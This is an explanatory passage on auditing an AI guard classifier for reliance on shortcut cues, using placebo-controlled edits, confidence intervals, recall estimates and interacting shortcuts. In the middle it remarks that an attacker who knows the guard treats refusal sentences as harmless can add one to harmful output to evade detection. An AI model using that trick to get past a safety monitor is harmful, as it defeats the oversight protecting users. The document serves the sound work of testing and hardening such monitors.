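Suppose a guard model catches 900 of 1,000 harmful responses, and auditors suspect that it treats a refusal sentence as a sign of a harmless response. They add such a sentence to each of the 900 responses it caught. As a placebo, they add a neutral sentence of similar length to a second copy of each. The refusal sentence reverses 180 decisions and the neutral sentence 30, so

net dependence = (180 − 30) / 900 = 16.7%

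The confidence interval depends on how far the two sets of reversals overlap. Let b be the number of responses that only the refusal sentence reverses, c the number that only the placebo reverses, and n the total of 900. Then

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

If all 30 placebo reversals are among the 180, b is 150 and c is 0, and the 95% interval runs from 14.2% to 19.1%. If none are, b is 180 and c is 30, and the interval runs from 13.7% to 19.6%. Either way, the guard clearly depends on the cue. But the formula assumes that the examples are independent. If the 900 responses are variations on 50 templates, the correct interval could be much wider.

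The result doesn't show how many harmful responses the guard will miss in deployment. That depends on q, the share of harmful responses in real traffic that contain a refusal sentence. If the original test responses had no such sentences and natural refusals have the same effect as inserted ones, the guard catches 90% of harmful responses without the cue and 75% of those with it:

recall = 90% − 15% × q

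If q is 2%, recall is 89.7%, so the shortcut hardly matters. If q is 60%, recall is 81%. Someone who learns about the cue can bring q close to 100% for their own messages by adding it.

The guard misses harmful responses more often when they contain a refusal, so auditors can't reliably estimate q, the share of harmful responses that contain one, from the responses it flags. If q is 20%, only about 17% of the correctly flagged responses will contain a refusal. A random sample of traffic avoids this bias, but harmful responses may be so rare that people would have to label a very large sample. To measure false alarms, which this audit doesn't cover, auditors would have to make the same edits to harmless responses.

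### Why a test for one cue can't rule out others

If the refusal sentence had reversed none of the 900 decisions, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that it reverses fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on similar responses. They couldn't say whether the classifier depends on keywords, formatting or length, because the edit left those unchanged.

Testing cues one at a time can also miss a classifier's dependence on two shortcuts if either one is enough to trigger a flag. Suppose a guard flags any prompt that scores above 2, and adds 3 points for an alarming word and 3 for phrasing the request as a command. A harmful prompt with both cues scores 6. Removing either one leaves 3, so the guard still flags the prompt and each separate test finds no dependence. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and the guard no longer flags the prompt. Ten suspected cues give 1,023 combinations to test,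 and the classifier may still depend on a cue that isn't on the list.

A classifier may still depend on other shortcuts after a known one is fixed. Reducing reliance on one shortcut can even increase reliance on others, according to the 2023 paper that introduced UrbanCars, the dataset with two planted shortcuts that Wang and Lu also used.

Rane and colleagues' method measures the share of variation in a layer's activations that the named cues and the label don't explain. A large unexplained share is only a partial warning, because it may come from an unnamed shortcut or from legitimate information that nobody has labelled. Testing on new sources can expose the harm from an unsuspected shortcut, but only if the cue no longer matches the label in those sources.
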